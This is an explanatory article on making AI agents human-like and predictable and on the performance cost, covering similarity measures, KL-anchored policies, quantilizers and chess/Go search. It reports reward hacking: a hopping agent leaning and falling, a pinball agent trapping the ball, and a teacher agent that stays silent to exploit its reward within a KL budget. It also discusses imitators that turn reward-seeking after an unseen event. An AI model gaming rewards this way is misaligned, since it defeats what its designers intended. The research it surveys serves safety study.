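# Human-like and predictable behaviour in AI agents, and whether it costs task performance

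## What counts as human-like and predictable behaviour

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to achieve a goal, such as winning a game, steering a car or completing office work. Some agents succeed in ways no person would. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to move a simulated robot hand. It opened a door in 96% of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of the hand and pulling, without gripping it properly.

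People who work beside an agent, or who have to step in when it goes wrong, need some idea of what it will do next. Researchers have therefore tried to make agents act more like people, or at least in ways people can foresee. Whether that makes the agents worse at their tasks depends partly on what "human-like" and "predictable" mean and how researchers measure them.

### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

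An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In each situation, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. It can put all the probability on one action or spread it over several. For example, a chess agent might play a knight move 60% of the time in a certain position and a pawn move the rest of the time.

In reinforcement learning, one of several ways to produce a policy, the agent tries things out, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can. The designers decide what earns reward. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) describes video-game agents that gained 1 point for reaching a target, lost 1 for dying, lost 0.01 for every step and earned a little for getting closer. None of these rewards or penalties concerned style, so an agent that arrived quickly lost nothing by bumping along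 walls or swinging the camera about, and these agents did both.

Imitation learning starts from recordings of people. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to do what the person did in each recorded situation. The training measures how closely each step matches the recording but not whether the task was completed, so a clone can fail where the people it copies succeeded. On the door task, Guo and colleagues' cloned agent opened the door about 2% of the time.

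In self-play, an agent learns by acting with or against copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, learned this way. It used no human games, so nothing in its training favoured human habits. McIlroy-Young et al. (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a program with AlphaZero's design on games between people instead. Their program, Maia, predicts the move a person would make, which is often not the best one available.

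### Five properties that come apart

Human-likeness is how closely an agent's behaviour matches what people do in the same situation, so matching their results is not enough. A chess engine weakened until it wins as often as a club player may still choose quite different moves, a mismatch McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found when they tested weakened engines. Human-likeness also depends on which people the agent is compared with, since a beginner and a master play the same position differently.

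Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what an agent will do. A thermostat is predictable because it turns the heating on when the room gets too cold, but it isn't human-like. Human behaviour is harder to predict. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built models to predict people's chess moves. The strongest uses the position, the recent moves and both players' ratings, and it predicts the player's move correctly 57.1% of the time.

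Legibility is how easily an observer can tell, from an agent's behaviour or written reasoning, what it is aiming at or how it reached a decision. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish it from predictability. Legible behaviour leaves little doubt about the agent's goal, while predictable behaviour leaves little doubt about the remaining steps once the goal is known. For example, a colleague who picks up her car keys at noon and says she is starving has made it clear that she is going to get lunch, but not where she will eat or which route she will take. A machine that runs the same unexplained routine every night is predictable, but its purpose may be unclear.

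Most machine-learning researchers use "interpretability" to mean how well a person can understand the computation that produces a system's actions. Writers on robot planning use the word more broadly, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) puts both legibility and predictability under the heading of interpretable behaviour. Understanding how a system works does not guarantee a good forecast of what it will do. The chess engine Stockfish, in the version that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested, scored positions by rules that human experts had written and searched ahead by a textbook method. A person can understand the rules and the method and still have no idea what the engine will play, because nobody can carry out the search in their head. People can also forecast a system's performance without understanding how it works. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023)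 points out that one can predict how well an AI system will perform by looking up its past accuracy.

Unlike the other four, trust belongs to the observer. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) defines it as an attitude one party has towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. Either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" only when it results from trustworthiness, so that a change in how trustworthy the system is would change how much people trust it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants followed a robot through a mock emergency with smoke and alarms, although half of them had watched the same robot guide badly a few minutes earlier. Their willingness to follow evidently had little to do with the robot's record.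 A finding that people trust an agent more after it becomes more human-like therefore doesn't show by itself whether the agent has improved or only appears to have.

### Comparing an agent with human records

Milani and colleagues note that there is no standard set of measures for human-likeness. When the actions are distinct and countable, as in chess, researchers usually measure move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the model's first choice is the move the person made.

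No model can score 100% on move matching, because different people (and the same person on different days) play different moves in the same position. The measure also favours a model that always plays the most common move over one that varies its play exactly as people do. If half of all players castle in a given position, 30% push a pawn and 20% trade queens, a model that always castles matches the human move 50% of the time. A model that chooses among the three moves in those proportions matches only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). *UniMaia* (2026) also reports "expected accuracy", the probability that a model gives to the move the person actually played, which has the same bias. In this example, a model that puts all its probability on castling scores 50%, while one that reproduces the human spread scores 38%.

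The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about human-likeness. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tuned a version of Maia to imitate each of sixteen chess champions. Adding a short look-ahead search reduced the average share of matched moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, which suggests that the model became less human-like. But the search also brought the model's overall distribution of moves closer to each champion's, reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and it is about 0.046 between one part of a champion's own games and the rest. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search, and the compression of board positions needed for the calculation, may blur the distributions and make them look alike for reasons unrelated to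 style.

Move-matching test sets are also selective. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the opening moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. There are good reasons for both cuts, but they remove what is probably people's most routine and most erratic play.

A robot hand's behaviour is a trajectory, a long sequence of positions and motor commands, rather than a series of choices from a list of moves. Comparing behaviours therefore means measuring how far apart two trajectories are. Dynamic time warping lines up two recordings by stretching some passages and squeezing others until the total gap between them is as small as possible. A person who opens a door slowly and one who opens it briskly then count as similar, as they should. But the comparison largely ignores pace, so an agent that makes human movements at an inhuman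 speed can still score well.

The Wasserstein distance ignores the order of movements. If each party's movements are represented as a heap of sand, with more sand where the hand spent more time, the distance is the least work needed to shovel one heap into the shape of the other. A film of a hand opening a door gives the same heap when played backwards. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses time warping instead for this reason, since the order of an animal's movements is part of what its simulator is meant to reproduce.

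Raw distances mean little by themselves, because some tasks involve longer or wilder movements than others. Guo and colleagues convert them into a normalised similarity score:

score = 1 − (agent distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance)

Here the agent distance is the gap between the agent's trajectories and people's, the human distance is the gap between one person's trajectories and another's, and the random distance is the gap between people's trajectories and those of an agent that acts at random. If these are 40, 20 and 100, the score is 1 − (40 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the agent is as close to people as people are to one another, and 0 means that it is no closer to them than the random agent is. Some agents score below 0. On the door task, with time warping applied to the positions, the agent that used the back of the hand scored −0.06.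 Another agent, trained with the reinforcement-learning method SAC and no human data, scored −0.39 while opening the door 43% of the time.

The score depends heavily on its two reference points. If the random agent in the worked example had been 60 away from people instead of 100, the agent being scored would have got 0.5, even with no change in its behaviour or people's. The human reference can also rest on very few recordings. Guo and colleagues had 25 per task and kept a tenth of them for testing, which is two or three. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) reuse the same data in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* and add that the recordings come from teleoperation, so "human" here means a person steering a simulated hand by remote control.

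Averaging can also make an agent seem human-like when it does something that none of the people it is compared with would do. Suppose one person walks round a pillar on the left and another on the right. If an agent walks straight into the pillar, its path is half as far from each of theirs as their paths are from each other, so it can score above 1.

### Asking people

Alternatively, human judges can assess the behaviour. In a two-choice test, a judge watches two videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and picks the human. Judges who cannot tell the difference choose the agent half the time, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. Guo and colleagues ran such a test with 19 judges, and their most convincing agent scored 39%.

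Milani and colleagues asked judges which of two ways of moving more closely resembled how people navigate in reality. They avoided asking which one a human controlled, because they wanted convincing game characters and did not want to deceive players. An agent passes if a statistical test finds no reliable difference between the judges' answers and coin flips. This rule is clear, but an agent can pass more easily when there are fewer judges, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference.

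In a ranking test, judges compare videos of agents with each other as well as with videos of people, and each contestant's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Guo and colleagues' best agent won 71% of the time and the human recordings won 74%, which they describe as comparable. The 39% from the direct test is a reason for more caution. A ranking score depends on the other contestants, and here they included several clumsy agents that were easy to beat.

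Both kinds of test measure what judges believe human behaviour looks like in a few seconds of video. They don't measure whether anyone could have predicted what the agent would do next. To test that, researchers pause the action and ask people to predict the next move. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people guess which of 36 squares an agent would take next in a board game, and reanalysed an earlier study with only four options. Random guesses are right a quarter of the time with four options and about 3% of the time with 36. With more options, nearly everyone is nearly always wrong, so marking answers right or wrong no longer separates people who understand the agent from people who do not.

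Their remedy is to give partial credit based on the agent's own ratings. Someone who guesses the square that the agent rated a close second gets more credit than someone who guesses a square it rated near the bottom. This only works for agents that rate every option. Also, two squares with similar ratings may look nothing alike to the person guessing.

In a less demanding forecasting test, Kandul and colleagues showed 119 people part of a simulated moon landing and asked whether it would succeed. The human and AI landings succeeded equally often, but people forecast the human ones correctly about nine percentage points more often. This is some evidence that unfamiliar behaviour is harder to anticipate, although a person can predict a crash without being able to predict which thruster will fire next.

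A related test measures simulatability, or how well someone can predict a system's outputs after reading its explanations. Human studies of simulatability are slow to run, and some researchers now use language models in place of the human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanations, in which case a high score is little evidence that the explanations would help a person.

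### The trade-off curve

One can plot agents on a chart with task performance on one axis and human-likeness on the other. The trade-off curve connects the best achievable combinations, where an agent can become more human-like only by performing worse, and vice versa. An agent below the curve can improve on both measures at once.

We can observe only the agents built so far, not the best performance possible at each level of human-likeness. Averaged over four hand tasks, the unconstrained method behind the back-of-the-hand door opener succeeded 68% of the time, with a similarity score of 0.10. When Guo and colleagues restricted it to short movements learned from people, similarity rose to 0.56 and success fell to 52%, which looks like a trade-off. Luqman and colleagues then stored the human movements in finer detail and raised similarity to 0.62 and success to 61%, so the earlier agent had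 not reached the best possible performance for its level of human-likeness. With a different learning algorithm, they report a similarity of 0.67 and the same 68% success rate as the unconstrained agent. That algorithm had an extra million training steps on recorded data, so the comparison is not quite equal. Even so, a drop in performance after one attempt at human-likeness may reflect the method more than a conflict between the two aims.

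## When theory predicts a trade-off

Restricting an agent to human-like behaviour takes options away from it. Let Π be all the policies the agent could follow, H the human-like ones among them, and J(π) the average score that a policy π earns on the task. Then

max J(π) over π in H ≤ max J(π) over π in Π

because the best policy in H also belongs to Π. If training always found the best policy on offer, a human-likeness constraint could never raise the score. It would cost nothing when one of the best policies happened to be human-like, and something whenever none was. Guo and colleagues set up their robot-hand problem this way. Their agent looks for the motor commands with the highest expected reward, but only among sequences that people produced. If the most reliable way to open the door is with the back of the hand, and nobody in the recordings did that, the agent has to settle for something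 less reliable.

The inequality does not show how large the loss will be. It also compares the best possible policies on a single score, but real training often stops well short of the best policy. The training score also may not be the one that matters when people are involved.

### How the cost can disappear

An agent that can choose from ten commands at each moment has a billion possible sequences of nine commands, and nearly all of them are useless twitching. With limited training time, it may do better by searching a short list of sensible movements, even though the full range includes everything on that list. Guo and colleagues gave their agents such a list, made up of short human movements, and they report higher success rates with it. But the method that trained an agent to open a door with the back of its hand, which already did well without the list, did worse with it. The reason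 might be that the list mainly helps agents that search badly. If so, the benefit should shrink as training methods improve.

Human data can also help a strong agent explore early in training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites AlphaStar, which reached expert human level at the video game StarCraft II. Its developers penalised it during self-play for departing from a policy learned from people, partly to help it explore.

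The trade-off can also disappear when the score depends on what people expect. Suppose two parties meet in a corridor and each keeps to one side. They score 1.0 if both keep right, 1.2 if both keep left and 0 if they block each other. Two copies of an agent that train together do best by keeping left. If one of them is then placed in a building where people keep right 90% of the time, it scores an average of 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 by keeping left and 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 by keeping right. The agent should keep left only if fewer than about 55% of people keep right.

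This is consistent with the inequality. The best policy for meeting people is to keep right, and the agent missed it because it trained to meet copies of itself. The agent does best by following the human convention more reliably than people do. If it copied their habits exactly, keeping right 90% of the time and left the rest, it would earn 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.822. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to fit in with local drivers even if copies of the car would have settled on a different convention. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, they found that a mild pull towards human play raised their agent's average score.

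An agent may also behave like a person because it works under the same limits. If using energy lowers a robot's score, so does wasted movement, and simulated walkers can end up with human-like gaits for this reason. Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose a path along the edge of a loading dock takes 10 seconds and a path set back from the edge takes 12. A perfectly steady robot should walk along the edge. But a robot that falls off 5% of the time and loses 100 seconds when it does will average 15 seconds on that path, so it should keep back from the edge, as a sensible person would. This argument applies only to limits that the agent shares with people, so it gives no reason for a wheeled robot to walk.

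### Planning around what an observer expects

In the corridor, surprising people lowers the score directly. Often it has costs that the score leaves out, such as a worried colleague or someone reaching for the off switch. Researchers in robot planning add these costs by hand. They want the robot to stay close to what an observer expects *it* to do, which may not be what a person would do in its place. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot choose the plan π that minimises

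cost(π) + α · distance(π, expected plan)

where α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to avoid surprising anyone. They imagine a robot that has to darken a bright room. If it has trouble moving around, smashing the light bulbs may be its cheapest plan. The people in the room don't know about its trouble and expect it to close the blinds or use the switch. With a large enough α, it will.

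The distance is hard to measure because the expected plan is in the observer's head. In Zhang and colleagues' method, people label each action in a set of example plans with the task it seems to serve, and a model learns to predict the labels. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that fit a task. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) instead fits three measures of the distance between plans to people's ratings of how much sense the plans made.

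In Zhang and colleagues' simulated rover task, where a program generated the labels, planning for predictability made plans only slightly longer. They put the increase at about 10%, though their figures for six trials average 24.6 steps instead of 23.1, an increase of 6.5%. They also had a real robot build towers from blocks that looked alike, though some were heavy. To avoid lifting a heavy block, the robot sometimes made extra moves with light ones, which looked pointless to anyone watching. Thirteen people labelled videos of the robot, and they could make sense of 97% of its actions when it planned for explicability and 78% when it only minimised cost. Zhang and colleagues tested only towers for which the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

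Adding cost and distance is a simplification, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges, and it can rule out useful compromises. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 10 and lies at distance 10 from the expected plan, which costs 16. A third plan costs 14 and lies at distance 5. Someone who will accept a cost of up to 15 would want the third plan, but no value of α will select it, because it beats the cheapest plan only when α is above 0.8 and the expected plan only when α is below 0.4.

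The block-stacking robot could also have kept its efficient plan and told people which blocks were heavy. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that weighs the two options. They measure the length of an explanation by the number of facts the robot has to correct in the observer's understanding of the situation. The planner minimises this length plus α times the plan's extra cost, so here a *larger* α makes the robot explain more and adapt its plan less to what people expect.

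They tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue task, in which 27 participants judged a robot's routes using a map that might be out of date. The robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Routes that already looked best on the participant's map had an average cost of 16 and needed none. Avoiding explanations altogether therefore roughly tripled the cost, though this ratio is approximate because the averages come from partly different sets of maps.

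Participants asked for an explanation about as often with the compromise routes as with the robot's best ones, since both looked wrong on their maps. The compromise routes made the explanations shorter, but the robot still had to give them. Even when a route was the best one on their own map, people asked about a third of the time, perhaps because the game penalized wrong answers more than questions. An agent that can easily explain itself seems able to avoid much of the loss in performance that comes with being predictable, but a robot in a collapsed building with a poor radio link may have to accept that loss.

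### Charging for departures from human behaviour

Often there is no single expected plan, only a record of the different things people do. Designers can then train an anchor policy τ on the human data and subtract a KL penalty from the agent's score. This is a cost that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from the anchor's. For a policy π, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

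with the sum running over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies are identical. It gets large when the agent often does things that the anchor almost never does, and it is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the anchor gives no probability at all. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If Q(a) is the value of action a, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

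where λ is the price of each nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a multiplier c for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − λ(log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1) + c = 0

Rearranging gives log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, and therefore

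π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent starts from the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this formula as an update of beliefs, with the anchor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula describes what economists call quantal response, in which people make worse mistakes less often.

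Suppose three actions have values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. People choose them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, so they rarely choose the best one. At λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁵ ≈ 103.9, 0.25 × e⁶ ≈ 100.9 and 0.05 × e⁹ ≈ 405.2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the last row of the table.

| Policy | Action A (0.5) | Action B (0.6) | Action C (0.9) | Expected value | KL from anchor (nats) |
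|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.545 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 66.6% | 26.3% | 7.1% | 0.555 | 0.005 |
| λ = 0.1 | 17.0% | 16.5% | 66.4% | 0.782 | 1.41 |

Lowering λ moves the agent along a trade-off curve. At each λ, no policy that stays as close to the anchor has a higher expected value than the solution, because such a policy would also have a higher penalised score. In this example, every gain in expected value moves the agent further from human behaviour.

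The same change can look abrupt or gradual depending on the measure of human-likeness. The agent's action probabilities shift smoothly, but its most probable action switches from A to C at λ ≈ 0.15. Move-matching accuracy counts only the most probable action, so it drops from 70% to 5% at that point.

In a game, the value of an action also depends on how the other players respond. Jacob and colleagues prove that a learning rule based on the same penalty still keeps the agent within a KL distance of its anchor proportional to 1/λ. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the agent's play comes closer to optimal as λ falls.

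This assumes that the agent's value estimates are right. Suppose the agent has overestimated action C, which is actually worth 0.3. The policy at λ = 0.1 then earns 0.384, while plain imitation of people earns 0.515. People's reluctance to choose C reflected information that the agent's estimates lacked. An anchor to human behaviour can therefore raise the agent's actual performance even while it lowers the performance predicted from its estimates.

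### Sampling from the better human actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the "quantilizer", an agent that limits the damage from such errors. It ranks actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might reflect how likely people are to take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its estimates.

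With q = 0.1 in the example above, the top tenth consists of C's 5% and another 5% from B, so the quantilizer chooses B or C with equal probability. The estimated value is 0.75.

Inside the top slice, each action keeps its human probability multiplied by 1/q, and outside it the probability is zero. An action on the boundary, like B, gets something in between. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was: P(a) ≤ τ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the designers failed to build into the estimates, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

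Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The harm can reach this limit. For example, C is worth 0.6 less than the agent thinks. People choose C with probability 0.05, so they lose 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 on average. The quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.5, so it loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is 10 times as much.

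Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher estimated value. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as people do, and all the hidden harm lay in that action, the rule would break the bound. Any rule that is safe against every possible pattern of harm must therefore respect this cap on each action. A quantilizer gets the most estimated value within the cap because it gives the actions with the highest estimated value as much probability as the cap allows, starting from the top.

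The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one in every ten thousand. Repetition makes this worse, because an agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely as it was among people. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of actions. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers do badly, along with settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

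*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, with mixed results. In one task, a hopping robot was meant to travel but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could keep bouncing and scoring for ever. The quantilizers, which learned from the better-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the real aim than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Most of the protection seems to have come from the human data, and selecting demonstrations that scored well on a flawed reward seems to have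 added little.

Carey also found that quantilizers offer the best worst-case guarantee if actions can turn out far worse than the stated reward suggests but not far better. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. It finds that choosing at random among high-reward options gives a weak guarantee, though still an improvement on ordinary reinforcement learning.

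*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a model of human behaviour adds little capability for the risk it brings, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that people would be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance would seem to improve while the risk grew, until the system failed, possibly without warning. It also points out that nobody has explained where a trusted base distribution would come from.

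### When the anchor is only a copy of people

In practice, the base distribution usually comes from a model trained on human data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such a model may not keep an agent close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent copy, with a KL(people‖imitator) of only 0.01 nats. An agent with a strong incentive to take the action could take it every time and be log(100) ≈ 4.6 nats from the imitator, but infinitely far from people. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could also take it every time.

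Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that more human data would reduce that 1% to zero. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might have produced the human record, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs behave like a person until a certain event happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, such a program fits the record exactly as well as one that goes on behaving like a person, and only its extra length lowers its weight.

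If describing the event, the reward and the search for a good policy takes k extra bits, the imitator must give a switch to reward-seeking after that event a relative weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ. Once the event occurs, the agent can seek reward almost optimally with a total KL divergence of roughly k bits, however long it continues. For simple events and simple rewards, k may be small. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extraordinarily slow. They compare it to the way self-driving car developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

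Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so they looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral's base model wrote the student's replies and also served as the anchor. A fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats limited how far the agent could diverge from the anchor over each conversation.

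The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, and empty exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of it. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly meets a student's remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

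A language model comparing transcripts preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. It also rated the base model "more complex/unpredictable" than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. Training had made the teacher both more predictable and less human-like. The experiment was small, with three usable runs at each budget, and its reward was deliberately poor. But it shows that a fairly tight limit on KL divergence can still allow behaviour that hardly any person would show.

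As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of human behaviour that still fits the record reasonably well and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns to it. If even one of them gives an action zero probability, the agent cannot take that action under any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator. If the true model of the demonstrators is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrators.

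These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent stops and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model predicts a 60–40 split between two actions and another predicts 30–70, the imitator assigns them 30% and 40%, and the agent asks for help the other 30% of the time. An earlier proof by Cohen and two other colleagues implies that these requests become rare as the imitator learns. But the cautious imitator is infeasible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximating it with a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour may limit a very capable agent's performance, and expect their approach to yield "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible.

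## Comparing game-playing agents with records of human play

Board games offer a direct test of whether strong agents have to behave strangely. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website that records each move, the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. Researchers can use these records to measure an agent's move-matching accuracy, which is how often it chooses the move the human played, over millions of positions. The players were simply trying to win, so the records show how people play outside a study. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which presents a method for predicting individual players' moves from small samples of their games, calls this kind of test "essentially an extensive human study".

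### Why weakening an engine doesn't make it human-like

McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted Lichess games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and took 10,000 games from each, or about 500,000 positions per band. The average rating on the site was 1525, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three-quarters of the time. These bands allow a stricter test than a single average would, because a good model of 1200-rated players should match them best and do worse on beginners and experts.

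Chess websites usually create weaker opponents by limiting how many moves ahead a strong engine searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish limited in this way and found that they matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The version that searched one move ahead matched more than the one that searched five ahead, and the versions that searched 11, 13 and 15 ahead scored almost the same, although they differ considerably in strength. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best match even for players rated 1100, who could not expect to beat it.

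The likely reason is that people and shallow engines make different mistakes. Beginners often overlook that they could lose a piece in two moves, which an engine that searches five moves ahead never does. But that engine cannot detect anything on the sixth move, even an obvious threat that a beginner might notice.

Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, can be weakened in another way, by stopping its self-play training early. The strongest of the eight versions tested matched up to 46% of human moves. No version was much better at matching the moves of players in one rating band than in another. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

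The nine Maia networks each learned from 12 million human games in a single rating band. Each network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from, and the networks' best accuracies ranged from about 51% to 53%. Accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, but this still equalled the best result of any chess engine on any band. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did.

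Maia chose its moves without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a short search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search, which gives engines much of their strength, also seemed to make them less human-like.

### Search with a pull towards human moves

Jacob and colleagues started from evidence that networks trained to imitate people can play worse than those people. The strongest Maia network seemed to do so except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, networks trained on the games of top players had reached only a middling expert level. These networks often picked the move a strong player would pick, but they didn't check where it led, as the player would.

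To supply that habit, Jacob and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search to networks trained on human games. The search tries out lines of play from the current position, 50 of them in these experiments. At each position along a line, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c_puct · τ(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines that include move a, and τ(a) is the probability that the human-trained network gives that move. N is the number of lines that have continued from this position, and N(a) is the number of those that tried move a. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search updates the averages for all the moves that led to it. The agent then chooses moves in proportion to how often the search tried them, or plays the one it tried most.

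The second term in the formula is a bonus for moves that people tend to play. The constant c_puct scales this bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries the move. Suppose people choose a natural move 80% of the time and a surprising one 20% of the time, and the search values them at 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If those values stay fixed, the search divides 49 lines between the two moves roughly as follows.

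| c_puct | Natural move | Surprising move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 21% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |

With a high c_puct, the agent does almost what people do. With a low one, it does what its value estimates recommend.

This selection rule works like the KL penalty described earlier. The search keeps adding lines to whichever move has the highest total, so the totals gradually even out. If π(a) is the share of lines that try move a, then N(a) is about π(a) · N, and evening out means that

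Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a), with λ = c_puct/√N

is about the same for every move. The same condition holds at the maximum of

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π)

because the derivative of the penalty term, −λ · KL(τ‖π), with respect to π(a) is λ · τ(a)/π(a). Jacob and colleagues rely on an earlier proof by Grill and colleagues that the search approximates this solution. The two policies have swapped places compared with the earlier penalty, so the cost is now highest when the agent neglects a move that people often play. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction made little practical difference. The formula for λ also shows that a longer search weakens the pull towards human play unless c_puct goes up with it.

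### Where strength and human-likeness rise together

Jacob and colleagues ran the search with the Maia network for 1900-rated players and with a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how often each agent matched human moves and how often it beat the same network playing without search, counting draws as half a win.

| c_puct | Chess: moves matched | Chess: win rate | Go: moves matched | Go: win rate |
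|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

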